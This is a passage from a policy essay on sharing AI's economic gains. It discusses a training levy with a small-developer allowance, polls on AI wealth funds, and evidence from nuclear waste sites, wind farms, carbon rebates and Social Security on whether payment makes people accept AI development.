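Established developers also have a head start if a new duty covers only future training, because newcomers would have to pay for material that their rivals had used for free. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, warned that a Republican proposal in the Senate might exempt existing models, "locking in an oligopoly that would control all future AI", according to S&P Global's *Senate Republican AI proposal at odds with White House on copyright, liability* (2026). A levy on sales avoids this advantage because it applies equally to old and new models.

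Users also benefit from an open market, because in Peukert's model the same royalty does more harm when few companies compete. A percentage levy is the duty least likely to reduce competition, and Faivre and Cen add that small companies can often meet a new tax obligation without hiring a compliance team. But a start-up would owe its $150,000 even in a year it made a loss.

Exempting each company's first $10 million of sales would solve most of that problem at little cost. The start-up would owe nothing, and the large developer would save $150,000 of its $750 million. Even if 1,000 companies used the whole allowance, the levy would raise only $150 million less than its full $3 billion. An allowance also works better than a cut-off that exempts only companies below a certain size. With a cut-off at $10 million, a company whose sales grew to $10.1 million would suddenly owe $151,500, compared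 with $1,500 under an allowance.

If the levy buys permission to train, the law would have to give small developers that permission even when they owe nothing, or they would still risk copyright lawsuits. Legislators would have to treat linked companies as one, or a large developer could divide its sales among subsidiaries and claim an allowance for each. Peukert suggests letting non-commercial researchers train for free, with a levy if somebody later sells a product based on their work. Without the later levy, a large developer could avoid paying by having a university train its models.

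## What people say they want from AI's gains

In American polls, most people say the public should share in the wealth from AI, but the size of the majority depends on the wording of the question.

The best-known figure, 69%, comes from the polling firm Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 adults, conducted on 18 and 19 June. Verasight asked whether they supported a proposal to make AI companies hand over half of their shares to a fund "owned by the American public". A random half read that "a Senator" had proposed it, and the rest read that Senator Bernie Sanders had.

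| Answer | "A Senator" (849 people) | Bernie Sanders (841 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

Naming Sanders lowered total support by five points to 64%, though chance alone could produce that gap between groups of this size. Republican support fell further, from 59% to 48%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

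The question had no "not sure" option, which probably inflated the 69%. In the same survey, Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, and 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. Many might have said the same about the bill, which was only weeks old.

The phrase "owned by the American public" may also have helped. Opinion Today (2026) reported that a July CNBC poll found voters "wary of government ownership in companies". Sanders's fund would fit both descriptions, because government appointees would vote the public's shares.

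Support looks weaker when a survey lists a payment alongside other policies. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a survey of another 1,000 adults on 3–8 June, which listed seven ideas and asked people to tick all those they would ask policymakers to adopt. The most popular was a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for all Americans, but only 39.9% ticked it. Free retraining (37.3%), easier unemployment benefits (36.3%) and an end to tax breaks for data centres (35.9%) were close behind. A ban on the use of AI was ticked by 17.7%, and "do nothing" by 8.7%.

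Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports a national survey by the nonprofit, which studies how companies treat the public. In the survey, 65% said everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate, including 75% of Democrats, 62% of Republicans and 57% of independents. Most groups preferred a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, while the youngest adults leaned towards public ownership, share transfers, retraining and safety research. The announcement omits the sample size and the exact question, so the result deserves less weight than Verasight's.

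### Cash or jobs

Cash is much less popular when the question is about unemployment. On 11 March 2026, Blue Rose Research, which also tests campaign messages for Democrats, asked 6,594 Americans how the government should protect people from job losses caused by AI. In its report *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 54% chose creating well-paid jobs, 17% chose giving people money directly, and 15% wanted no intervention.

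Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found a smaller gap when it asked about each policy separately. A tax on AI companies had 74% support if it paid for job training or job creation, 70% if it paid for unemployment insurance, and 59% if it paid for a basic income.

People can want both cash and jobs without contradicting themselves. Just Capital asked about sharing wealth, and Blue Rose asked about replacing lost work. A dispatcher who has lost her job might welcome $1,000 a year as her share of AI's profits and still think it a poor answer to unemployment.

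Blue Rose also asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that the largest group said every citizen should own an equal share of the machines. Even Trump voters preferred broad sharing to private ownership. But most people did not welcome a life without jobs, and they preferred guaranteed work to a universal basic income.

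### Which reason for payment people accept

These pollsters ask whether to share the gains but rarely ask why. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, did ask why in a dialogue it ran with the Windfall Trust. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes the dialogue, which included 1,041 people in 64 countries. Participants answered set questions, explained their answers in their own words and voted on what others had written.

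The largest group, 46%, chose the common-inheritance argument, that everyone should benefit because AI draws on knowledge humanity built up together. Another 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs. Only 13% chose the data-as-labour argument, that people deserve payment because developers trained AI on their personal data without consent. The common-inheritance argument led in every income group, but compensation for lost jobs led narrowly in Europe (41% to 39%) and clearly in the Middle East and North Africa, where 50% chose it.

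The sample limits what these figures can show. The project recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67% of them were under 35. Participants were also unusually urban and comfortable with technology, and 98% encountered AI at least once a week. Each country supplied only 16 people on average. The project says the dialogue is not a nationally representative poll, so the order of the three reasons is more useful than the exact percentages.

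The 13% is also weak evidence about support for professional creators, because the option referred to personal data. Support for them is much higher when a question mentions them. In a YouGov poll of 2,221 British adults commissioned by Cambridge University Press & Assessment, 67% said companies should pay creators for the content they use to train AI and 9% said they should not, according to InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*. In Australia, Minderoo's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright* also found majority support for a fair deal for creators, paid for by AI companies rather than taxpayers.

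On the other side of the British debate, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, published a poll in February 2026. It concluded that voters support rules that enable AI training in Britain, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). Voters may well want both British AI and payment for British authors, in which case a sponsor that asks about only one will find support for it.

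Together, the surveys suggest that people accept the novelist's claim as a creator and the nurse's claim to a share of a common inheritance. The forum user's claim to wages for her posts has the least support, but Raghavan and Schneier's slogan for their AI Dividend relies on it.

Payment may also not be enough to get people's permission. In May 2024 YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought developers should not be able to train models on internet data at all, while 20% thought they should.

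### Free services at home, cash from a global fund

Participants in the dialogue gave two answers that seem to conflict. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services such as health care and housing, and only 10% chose cash. When asked how a global AI fund should deliver its help, 67% chose cash sent directly to people, and 9% chose government grants or better public services.

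The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but do not trust public institutions to provide them. Some 56% of respondents distrusted their government to do what is right, and 27% trusted it. The most common worry about an AI wealth fund was corruption in distributing the money (48.7%), followed by government interference (32.2%).

Distrust is a plausible explanation, but the two questions also differ in scale. A person could trust her town to run a clinic but doubt that an office on another continent could do it, and so sensibly choose cash from the global fund. One way to test the project's explanation is to check whether people who trust their governments choose cash less often.

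When money was short, about 55% of participants would give more to fewer people in real need rather than spread it thinly, and 64% would start in the poorest regions even if AI had not caused the poverty there. Both preferences count against Sanders's plan to pay American citizens only, and all of them equally. But participants were choosing between need and either efficiency or breadth, and Americans asked about sending "their" money abroad could answer very differently.

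Participants in the dialogue were also asked who should run such a fund. While the fund was small, 52% preferred a team of experts, but once it reached global scale, 69% preferred a large representative council. On how to choose the council's members, 48% favored selecting them mainly for their expertise, 34% favored elections, and 11% favored appointment by governments. The president would appoint the members of Sanders's commission, which is closest to the least popular of these three methods.

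People might not trust a fund that AI companies controlled either. In Verasight's June survey, only 9% of Americans thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly to protect the public, while 43% thought they did so mainly to benefit themselves.

### Questions without a price

None of the questions about sharing AI's wealth included what sharing it would cost respondents. Sanders's transfer would roughly halve the value of each existing share in an AI company, including shares in retirement accounts. In a Blue Rose survey from December 2025, 38% of Americans said they had a retirement account or other investments. Some people with such investments might have answered Verasight's question differently if it had included the loss in share value.

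Even a small cost can reduce support for data centres. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area, but only 23% did if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12% if it added $50. A levy that raised the price of a $20 subscription by 30 cents would cost people far less than either amount, so it might keep most of its support, though pollsters would need to test this.

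Many opinions about AI are also loosely held. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports on interviews with the same 1,241 people in February–March and June–July 2026. The share who expected AI to harm the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%, but the correlation between people's first and second answers was only 0.64. Many people had changed their answers, but in opposite directions, so the changes roughly cancelled out. Opinions on an unfamiliar wealth fund are unlikely to be firmer.

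People can want AI companies' money without wanting AI. In Verasight's survey, adults under 30 supported the stock transfer most, with 81% in favour when the question did not name Sanders. Yet only 21% of them thought AI companies did more good than harm. Among people over 65, 32% thought so, and 62% supported the transfer. Some of the young supporters may see taking half of the companies as a punishment, in which case they would feel no obligation to accept what the companies built next.

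### Is money the main objection?

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults interviewed on 24–28 September thought the pace was too fast, while a quarter thought it was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who thought it was too fast at 63% in February.

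About eight in ten adults in the September poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Money could help protect workers, though the preference for jobs over cash suggests that it would help only partly, and it would do nothing to keep AI under human control. When the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, had 1,007 likely voters choose between policies in June, they preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

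Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect in 13 areas over the next ten years. The table shows the share who expected benefit minus the share who expected harm.

| Area | Net expectation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical research | +41 |
| The economy | −19 |
| Household utility costs | −24 |
| Employment and jobs | −46 |
| Children's safety online | −50 |
| Privacy and data security | −63 |

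People worried much less about utility bills and the economy than about privacy and children's safety, which no dividend would improve. Most Americans also do not yet feel that AI has cost them money. In Verasight's June survey, 63% said AI companies had made no difference to their finances, and 25% said the companies had made their finances worse. In the same survey, 85% were at least somewhat concerned about AI systems that humans could no longer control.

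Still, a sense of unfairness appears across the polls. In a March Blue Rose poll of 2,716 people, 56% distrusted leaders' claims that AI will bring productivity that benefits everyone. Sharing the gains fairly would address that complaint directly. These attitudes are also mostly American. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that majorities in most countries think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, so payment might have less hostility to overcome elsewhere.

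Data centres give people something nearby to object to. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to building them locally rose from 49% to 61% between the center's two surveys, even though general views of AI hardly changed. Frequent users of AI were much less pessimistic about its effect on the country than people who never used it, but they opposed local data centres almost as often (60% compared with 64%).

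In March, 71% of Americans told Gallup they opposed a data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* also reports the reasons opponents gave in their own words in April. Half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and only about one in five mentioned economic costs, including higher bills.

The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a survey of more than 3,200 adults published in June by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, asked those who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000. That is nearly ten years of the $1,029 dividend that Sanders promises, or about 900 years of payments from a 5% public stake in Anthropic. The question described a company that was willing to negotiate, so some people may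 have named a high opening price. But 22% of non-supporters said they would need more than $1 million, which is in practice a refusal.

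## Whether payment makes people accept the activity that funds it

Many Americans will name a price in a survey for supporting a local data centre, but their answers don't commit them to anything. A better test would offer an AI dividend, royalty or stake to some people, chosen at random, and nothing to the rest, then ask everyone whether AI development should continue. The closest published experiments on AI mostly test related but different questions, so much of the evidence comes by analogy from other things that governments and companies have paid people to live with, such as nuclear waste, wind farms and carbon taxes.

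### What experiments on AI have tested

The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close to testing whether payment makes people accept the activity that funds it. The institute used a before-and-after survey of four randomly assigned groups to learn what kinds of investment people would want from companies that build data centres. But a town could welcome a company's money for its schools without accepting the development of more capable AI.

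Most other experiments give people information instead of money. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) describes a registered trial in which 1,500 people would watch short economics videos and then answer questions about jobs, taxes and AI regulation. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (2024), Magistro, Loewen and colleagues told about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States that a manufacturer was introducing labour-saving technology, then asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the decision was fair.

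| What people read about | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|
| Job and wage losses only | 3.23 |
| Gains and losses, without figures | 3.68 |
| Gains and losses, with figures | 3.37 |

Disclosing the gains made automation seem fairer, but describing them vaguely worked better than giving exact figures. Magistro and colleagues suggest that people who weren't given figures imagined a better outcome than the figures showed. A government might likewise win more approval by promising "a share in AI's gains" than by announcing that the share is $29 a year.

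Among the people who saw figures, prices mattered most. They rated the company's decision fairer when it halved its prices (3.52 on average) than when it left them unchanged (3.19). Cheaper goods are one way to share gains with everyone, so this is mildly encouraging for a dividend, though halving the price of a car is worth far more than most of the AI payments on offer. None of the information changed which government policies people wanted, even when it made the company's decision seem fairer. All three groups preferred retraining to every other response, including a basic income.

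Other researchers have asked what people would do with their own data. In *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025) found that a marketplace can make people more willing to sell their Twitter data, even at low prices. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) showed 1,039 American workers a video about what AI can do at work. A randomly chosen group also learned from the video that employers can train such systems on records of their staff. Those workers became less willing to document what they do, and 70% of them wanted the right to sell their own work data.

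In Cullen and colleagues' economic model, individual ownership of data can leave workers worse off, because their knowledge overlaps and each sale weakens the others' bargaining position. If workers own the data and bargain collectively, both they and the employer gain. That is a good argument for collective payment, but the experiment did not test whether paid workers would come to accept the AI.

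Survey answers may also overstate what people will do. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, the campaign group that produced *Building Consensus*, 84% of voters said they would be more likely to support a new power plant if it came with discounts on their electricity bills. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) compared what people said they would do with what they did. They asked 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy whether they would sign an online petition about automation and AI. Almost 43% said they would, but about 3% did.

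### A Swiss village and its nuclear waste

In 1993 Switzerland was considering the village of Wolfenschiessen as a site for low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed 305 residents, and 50.8% said they would accept the repository (*The Cost of Price Incentives*, 1997). The interviewers then asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament paid every resident a yearly sum, which ranged from $2,175 to $6,525 in different interviews. Acceptance fell to 24.6%. When the interviewers raised the offer for those who had refused, only one person changed their mind.

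Economists call this crowding out, meaning that a payment weakens people's existing motive for doing something. Many residents seem to have felt a duty to accept the waste because their country had produced it and had to put it somewhere. Once they were offered money, they treated the decision as a sale instead of a duty.

Suppose a resident thinks it would take $5,000 a year to make up for the worry of living near the repository, but her sense of duty would lead her to tolerate up to $6,000 worth of worry unpaid. She accepts without payment. If an offer of $4,000 destroys her sense of duty, she refuses, because the money does not make up for the worry. She would accept $5,500. On this account, a small payment can make residents less willing to accept the repository than either a large payment or none.

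Frey and Oberholzer-Gee considered whether the offer had instead made people think the repository was more dangerous, but few residents said it had. Some may have been holding out for more money, but then the higher offers should have persuaded more than one of them.

In 1994, after the developer had promised Wolfenschiessen millions of dollars a year, about three fifths of the village's voters backed the repository. The fall to 24.6% in the survey therefore did not predict how the village would vote once the offer was real and residents had discussed it. Voters in the whole canton narrowly blocked the repository in 1995 and blocked it again in 2002.

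Crowding out can also persist after the financial incentive ends. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten nurseries in Haifa, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late collections at those six roughly doubled, apparently because parents felt they were paying for the extra time. The number stayed high after the nurseries dropped the fine. If the same happened with an AI dividend, cancelling the dividend would not restore the goodwill that existed before it.

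In the United States, though, payment can't erode much goodwill. Few people feel a civic duty to accept advanced AI the way the villagers felt one to accept their country's waste, and most already want development to slow down. Payment is more likely to crowd out the motives of people who supply data freely. *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) argues that systems for collecting AI data often favour speed and scale over people's own reasons for contributing, which lowers both engagement and quality. The forum user has explained boiler repair for ten years because she likes helping strangers, and a $44 royalty might mainly make her notice how badly the work pays.

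### Where payments helped

South Korea twice tried paying a community to host a nuclear waste site, with opposite results. In 2003 the head of Buan county applied to host the site in return for regional aid, without first asking the residents. They protested for months and then organised their own vote, in which about 92% opposed the plan. The government responded with a law that offered the host 300 billion won (then about $290 million), required a local referendum, and ruled out storing spent fuel, the most dangerous waste, at the site. Four places competed in November 2005, and Gyeongju won with 89.5% in favour.

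The money came to roughly $1,000 per Gyeongju resident, although it went to the city and not to individuals. Critics complained that local officials had campaigned hard for a yes, so the vote was hardly a neutral test. Nobody can separate the effect of the money from that of the referendum or the ban on spent fuel. But Buan had also been promised money, and the promise didn't win acceptance there.

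Wind farms show a similar difference between paying neighbours and giving them control. Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen (2010) compared the Scottish island of Gigha, where the community owns the turbines, with nearby Kintyre, where companies do. People on Gigha were more positive about wind power. But they had bought the island from its private owner a few years earlier, so they may have been unusually enthusiastic about running things themselves.

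Denmark used to require wind developers to offer at least a fifth of the shares in a project to people living nearby. Marie Leer Jørgensen, Helle Tegner Anker and Jesper Lassen (2020) found that such schemes did little to increase local acceptance, and that some neighbours saw them as bribery. Those neighbours had to spend their own money to buy shares in a project that a company had already planned.

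Taxes from data centres nearly doubled school spending in Loudoun County, Virginia, while homeowners' tax rates fell (Stan, 2026, *Americans oppose AI data centres more than any building*). But the share of Virginia voters comfortable with a new data centre in their community fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026, according to a Washington Post-Schar School poll (Development Docket, 2026, *Virginia Voters Turn Sharply Against Data Centers*).

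Most Virginians live outside Loudoun and get little of its tax money, so the statewide fall does not prove that the money failed. But Zhang and Siddiki report in *Data centers’ neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* that people in northern Virginia, who have lived with data centres for years, are also resisting new ones. The money has at least not prevented that resistance.

One reason may be that people do not expect to benefit. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes an experiment in which 809 Americans each judged one of four facilities: a data centre, a warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. People were more willing to accept a facility if they thought it would benefit their town, and they expected the least local benefit from data centres. Data centres were also the only facility that people expected to benefit their state more than their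 town, and the country more than their state.

A visible local payment might correct that impression, but it would have to outweigh more than higher bills. In a YouGov survey reported in Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026), concern about a community's quality of life mattered twice as much as electricity prices in explaining who supported data centres. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) reports that voters rejected all 42 data centre proposals on American ballots in November 2026.

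### Carbon rebates that people did not notice

A carbon tax with a rebate is the closest existing policy to an AI dividend, because the government charges for an activity and returns the money to everyone. *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support* (Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2022) studied Canada and Switzerland, the two countries that had tried it.

Canada began charging C$20 per tonne of carbon dioxide in April 2019 in provinces without an adequate scheme of their own, and gave households a rebate through their income tax returns. About 80% of households got back more than they paid. Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed people in five provinces before the charge began and four more times up to May 2020. They asked about the federal rebate in summer 2019, when it applied in Ontario and Saskatchewan.

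| | Ontario | Saskatchewan |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who knew they had received a rebate | 55% | 75% |
| Average amount they thought their household got | C$149 | C$268 |
| Average true amount | C$217 | C$444 |

In Ontario, support for carbon pricing ended within two percentage points of where it started. In Saskatchewan, it rose five points, but only to 32%.

To test whether people undervalued the rebate because they did not know its size, the researchers showed a random half of 605 people in these two provinces a mock-up of their own tax return with the true rebate marked. Support for the tax did not change. More people then thought the rebate failed to cover their costs, although most households received more than the tax cost them. This effect was concentrated among Conservative supporters, who may have compared a precise rebate with an exaggerated idea of what the tax cost them.

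Swiss residents got their carbon tax rebate as a discount on their health insurance, worth 5.35 francs a month in 2019. After more than ten years of the scheme, 85% of the 1,050 people surveyed did not know they received it. The researchers asked half of the sample to find their insurance form and showed them where the discount appeared. This raised support for the existing tax by about 0.19 points on a four-point scale but had no effect on support for a higher tax. An AI dividend could similarly make people a little happier with today's AI without making them accept more of it.

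Party loyalty mattered much more than the rebate. The Liberals had introduced carbon pricing in Canada, and the Conservatives had campaigned against it. By the last survey round, 75% of Liberal supporters in Ontario backed the policy, compared with 32% of Conservative supporters. In Saskatchewan, the figures were 81% and 13%.

Fremstad, Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) got a more hopeful initial result in *The role of rebates in public support for carbon taxes*. They gave people in the United States and Switzerland a personal estimate of what a carbon tax would cost them and what they would get back. Rebates raised support in both countries, mainly among people on lower incomes. Most of the American sample backed a tax as high as $230 per tonne if it came with a rebate. But when people also read political messages about carbon pricing, the effect of the rebate shrank or disappeared. Any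 AI dividend would face similar political messages from the start.

Canada's government later made its rebate easier to notice. From 2022 it paid the money every three months, mostly by direct deposit, and in 2024 it changed the name to the Canada Carbon Rebate after complaints that some banks gave the deposits unhelpful labels. By then an Ontario family of four was due C$1,120 a year. The Conservatives promised to "axe the tax", and in March 2025 the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, ended the consumer carbon charge. Households got their last rebate that April.

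Few Canadians fought to keep the carbon rebate, although most of them got back more than they paid in the tax. Drivers saw petrol prices every week but the rebate only four times a year, and many people believed they were losing money overall. The charge ended along with the rebate, so losing the rebate did not feel like a cut. Carney kept the separate carbon price for large industrial emitters. It gave households no rebate, but it did not appear on their petrol receipts either. For AI, this suggests that a charge hidden in company accounts could outlast a generous dividend whose cost customers can see.

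### Why pensioners defend Social Security

Social Security, America's public pension scheme, is the standard example of a payment whose recipients came to defend it. Congress passed it in 1935, and monthly payments began in 1940. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell shows how the scheme helped turn older Americans from one of the less politically active age groups into the most active. The pension gave them the time and money to take part in politics, and a reason to do so, since they had a benefit to protect.

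Poorer people usually participate less in politics than richer people, but Campbell found that poorer pensioners were especially likely to take political action over Social Security, because they depended on it most. In 2005 the newly re-elected President George W. Bush proposed diverting some Social Security taxes into private accounts. Pensioners' organisations campaigned against the plan, and neither house of Congress voted on it.

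Policy feedback like this works best when people can see a benefit, receive it regularly and trace it to a decision that politicians could reverse. The benefit must also be worth organising to defend. Social Security arrives every month in the recipient's name, and the average retired worker gets about $2,000. The $1,029 a year that Sanders promised would equal about two weeks of that pension.

Many recipients do not recognise even a monthly pension as a government benefit. The political scientist Suzanne Mettler reports in *The Submerged State* (2011) that 44% of Social Security recipients said they had never used a government social programme. The figure was 60% among people who claimed the tax deduction for mortgage interest, which reaches them as a smaller tax bill. Private copying levies also seem to go largely unnoticed.

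Recipients also need some way to organise if they are to defend a payment. Pensioners are close in age, share many interests and have a lobby group with millions of members. Most also feel they have earned their pensions through decades of payroll taxes. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted those taxes to create that feeling, so that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the scheme. Canada's rebate went to nearly everyone, and its recipients had no organisation and little sense of having earned it. Alaskans did come to defend a universal dividend, after decades of payments they regarded as their share of the state's oil.

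Policy feedback gives people a reason to defend a payment, but not necessarily the activity that funds it. Pensioners can fight for their pensions while disliking payroll taxes. An AI dividend could lead voters to demand larger payments, higher taxes on AI companies, and stricter limits on what those companies build. They would defend AI development itself only if they believed that slowing it would reduce their payments, and if that loss worried them more than the technology did.

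### Having a say

People often accept a decision they dislike if they think it was made fairly. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts, and about half of them again a year later. Whether people saw the authorities as legitimate depended more on whether they thought officials had listened to them and treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted.

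Surveys cannot fully separate fair treatment from a good result, because people who get the result they want tend to think the process was fair. Benjamin Olken (2010) avoided this problem with an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages choosing local projects such as roads and wells. Some villages decided at meetings, which local elites usually dominated, and others held a direct vote. The two methods mostly produced similar projects, yet villagers who had voted were much more satisfied and thought the choice was fairer.

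Letting residents vote on how to spend an AI fund would cost little and might have the same effect. But Olken's villagers voted on the projects they were judging, while a vote on whether AI money should go to clinics or cheques would not give people a say in what the companies build.

Procedure also has a limited effect on whether people accept a decision. In a series of experiments by Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) on decisions that people cared about, acceptance depended far more on whether people liked the outcome than on how the decision was reached. A nurse who thinks advanced AI might endanger her children is unlikely to accept it just because she was allowed to speak at a public hearing.

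People may also need to have a say more than once. Almost all the creative workers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) thought AI could not yet replace them, but many worried about what it would do later. Someone who agreed to training because they felt safe from replacement might want to withdraw as the systems improved. The people of Gyeongju could vote once because they knew what kind of waste was coming, but nobody can describe the AI systems of 2030 to voters with the same confidence.

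### When payment looks like a bribe

Suppose the nurse believes that companies should not build AI systems that humans might lose control of, and a fund starts paying her $1,029 a year. The money doesn't make the systems safer, and sending it back wouldn't stop anyone from building them. If the companies cite her cashed cheques as evidence that she consents, they are treating compensation for a loss as permission to take a risk. She could reasonably call that a bribe, or something worse, since someone offered a bribe can usually refuse the deal.

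Payments also have the most influence on people who need money. In the National Security Institute's survey, the median payment people wanted in return for supporting a data centre was $10,000 in households earning under $75,000 a year and $50,000 in those earning over $150,000. A flat payment of $10,000 would therefore persuade many poorer residents and few rich ones. The poorer residents might be no less worried about the data centre but less able to turn down the money.

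Who offers the payment also matters, because people who distrust a company will probably look for a catch in what it offers. Participants in Cole's experiment rated data centre developers as the most opportunistic of the four kinds of builder, meaning the most likely to break promises and hurt a community to get ahead. In a poll by the Rainey Center, a think tank, 61% of voters wanted Congress to turn the industry's voluntary pledge on data centres into binding law, and only 15% thought the pledge was enough.

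Addressing people's fears about AI safety directly may increase acceptance more than paying them. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that 57% of likely voters would keep out a local data centre that came with no AI-specific rules, and 21% would allow it. With safety guardrails, 38% would keep it out and 47% would allow it. The real effect may be smaller, because the institute campaigns for such rules and used the appealing word "guardrails" without specifying what they would be. But HCAMag's *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* describes a survey in which 81% of Americans wanted the federal government to have the power to block risky AI systems, a larger majority than any payment to individuals has attracted.

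Supporters of payment can reasonably reply that a bribe depends on the recipient doing what the payer wants, whereas a dividend set by law would go to every resident, including those who spend it on a campaign to shut the companies down. If the nurse is owed a share of the gains, that does not depend on whether the money changes her mind. Withholding it until everyone agrees about safety would leave her facing the same risk with $1,029 less.

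Many countries compensate people for harm without treating the payment as a substitute for safety. The United States taxes vaccines at 75 cents per dose for each disease they prevent, and uses the money to pay the few people they injure. In return, manufacturers get protection from most lawsuits. Regulators still decide which vaccines are safe enough to sell, and a company cannot win approval by paying more into the fund.

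This reply shows that paying people can be fair, but not that payment will make them accept AI. The reply is also much weaker if the money comes from a fund that holds only AI shares, because every vote for caution would reduce the voters' own dividends.
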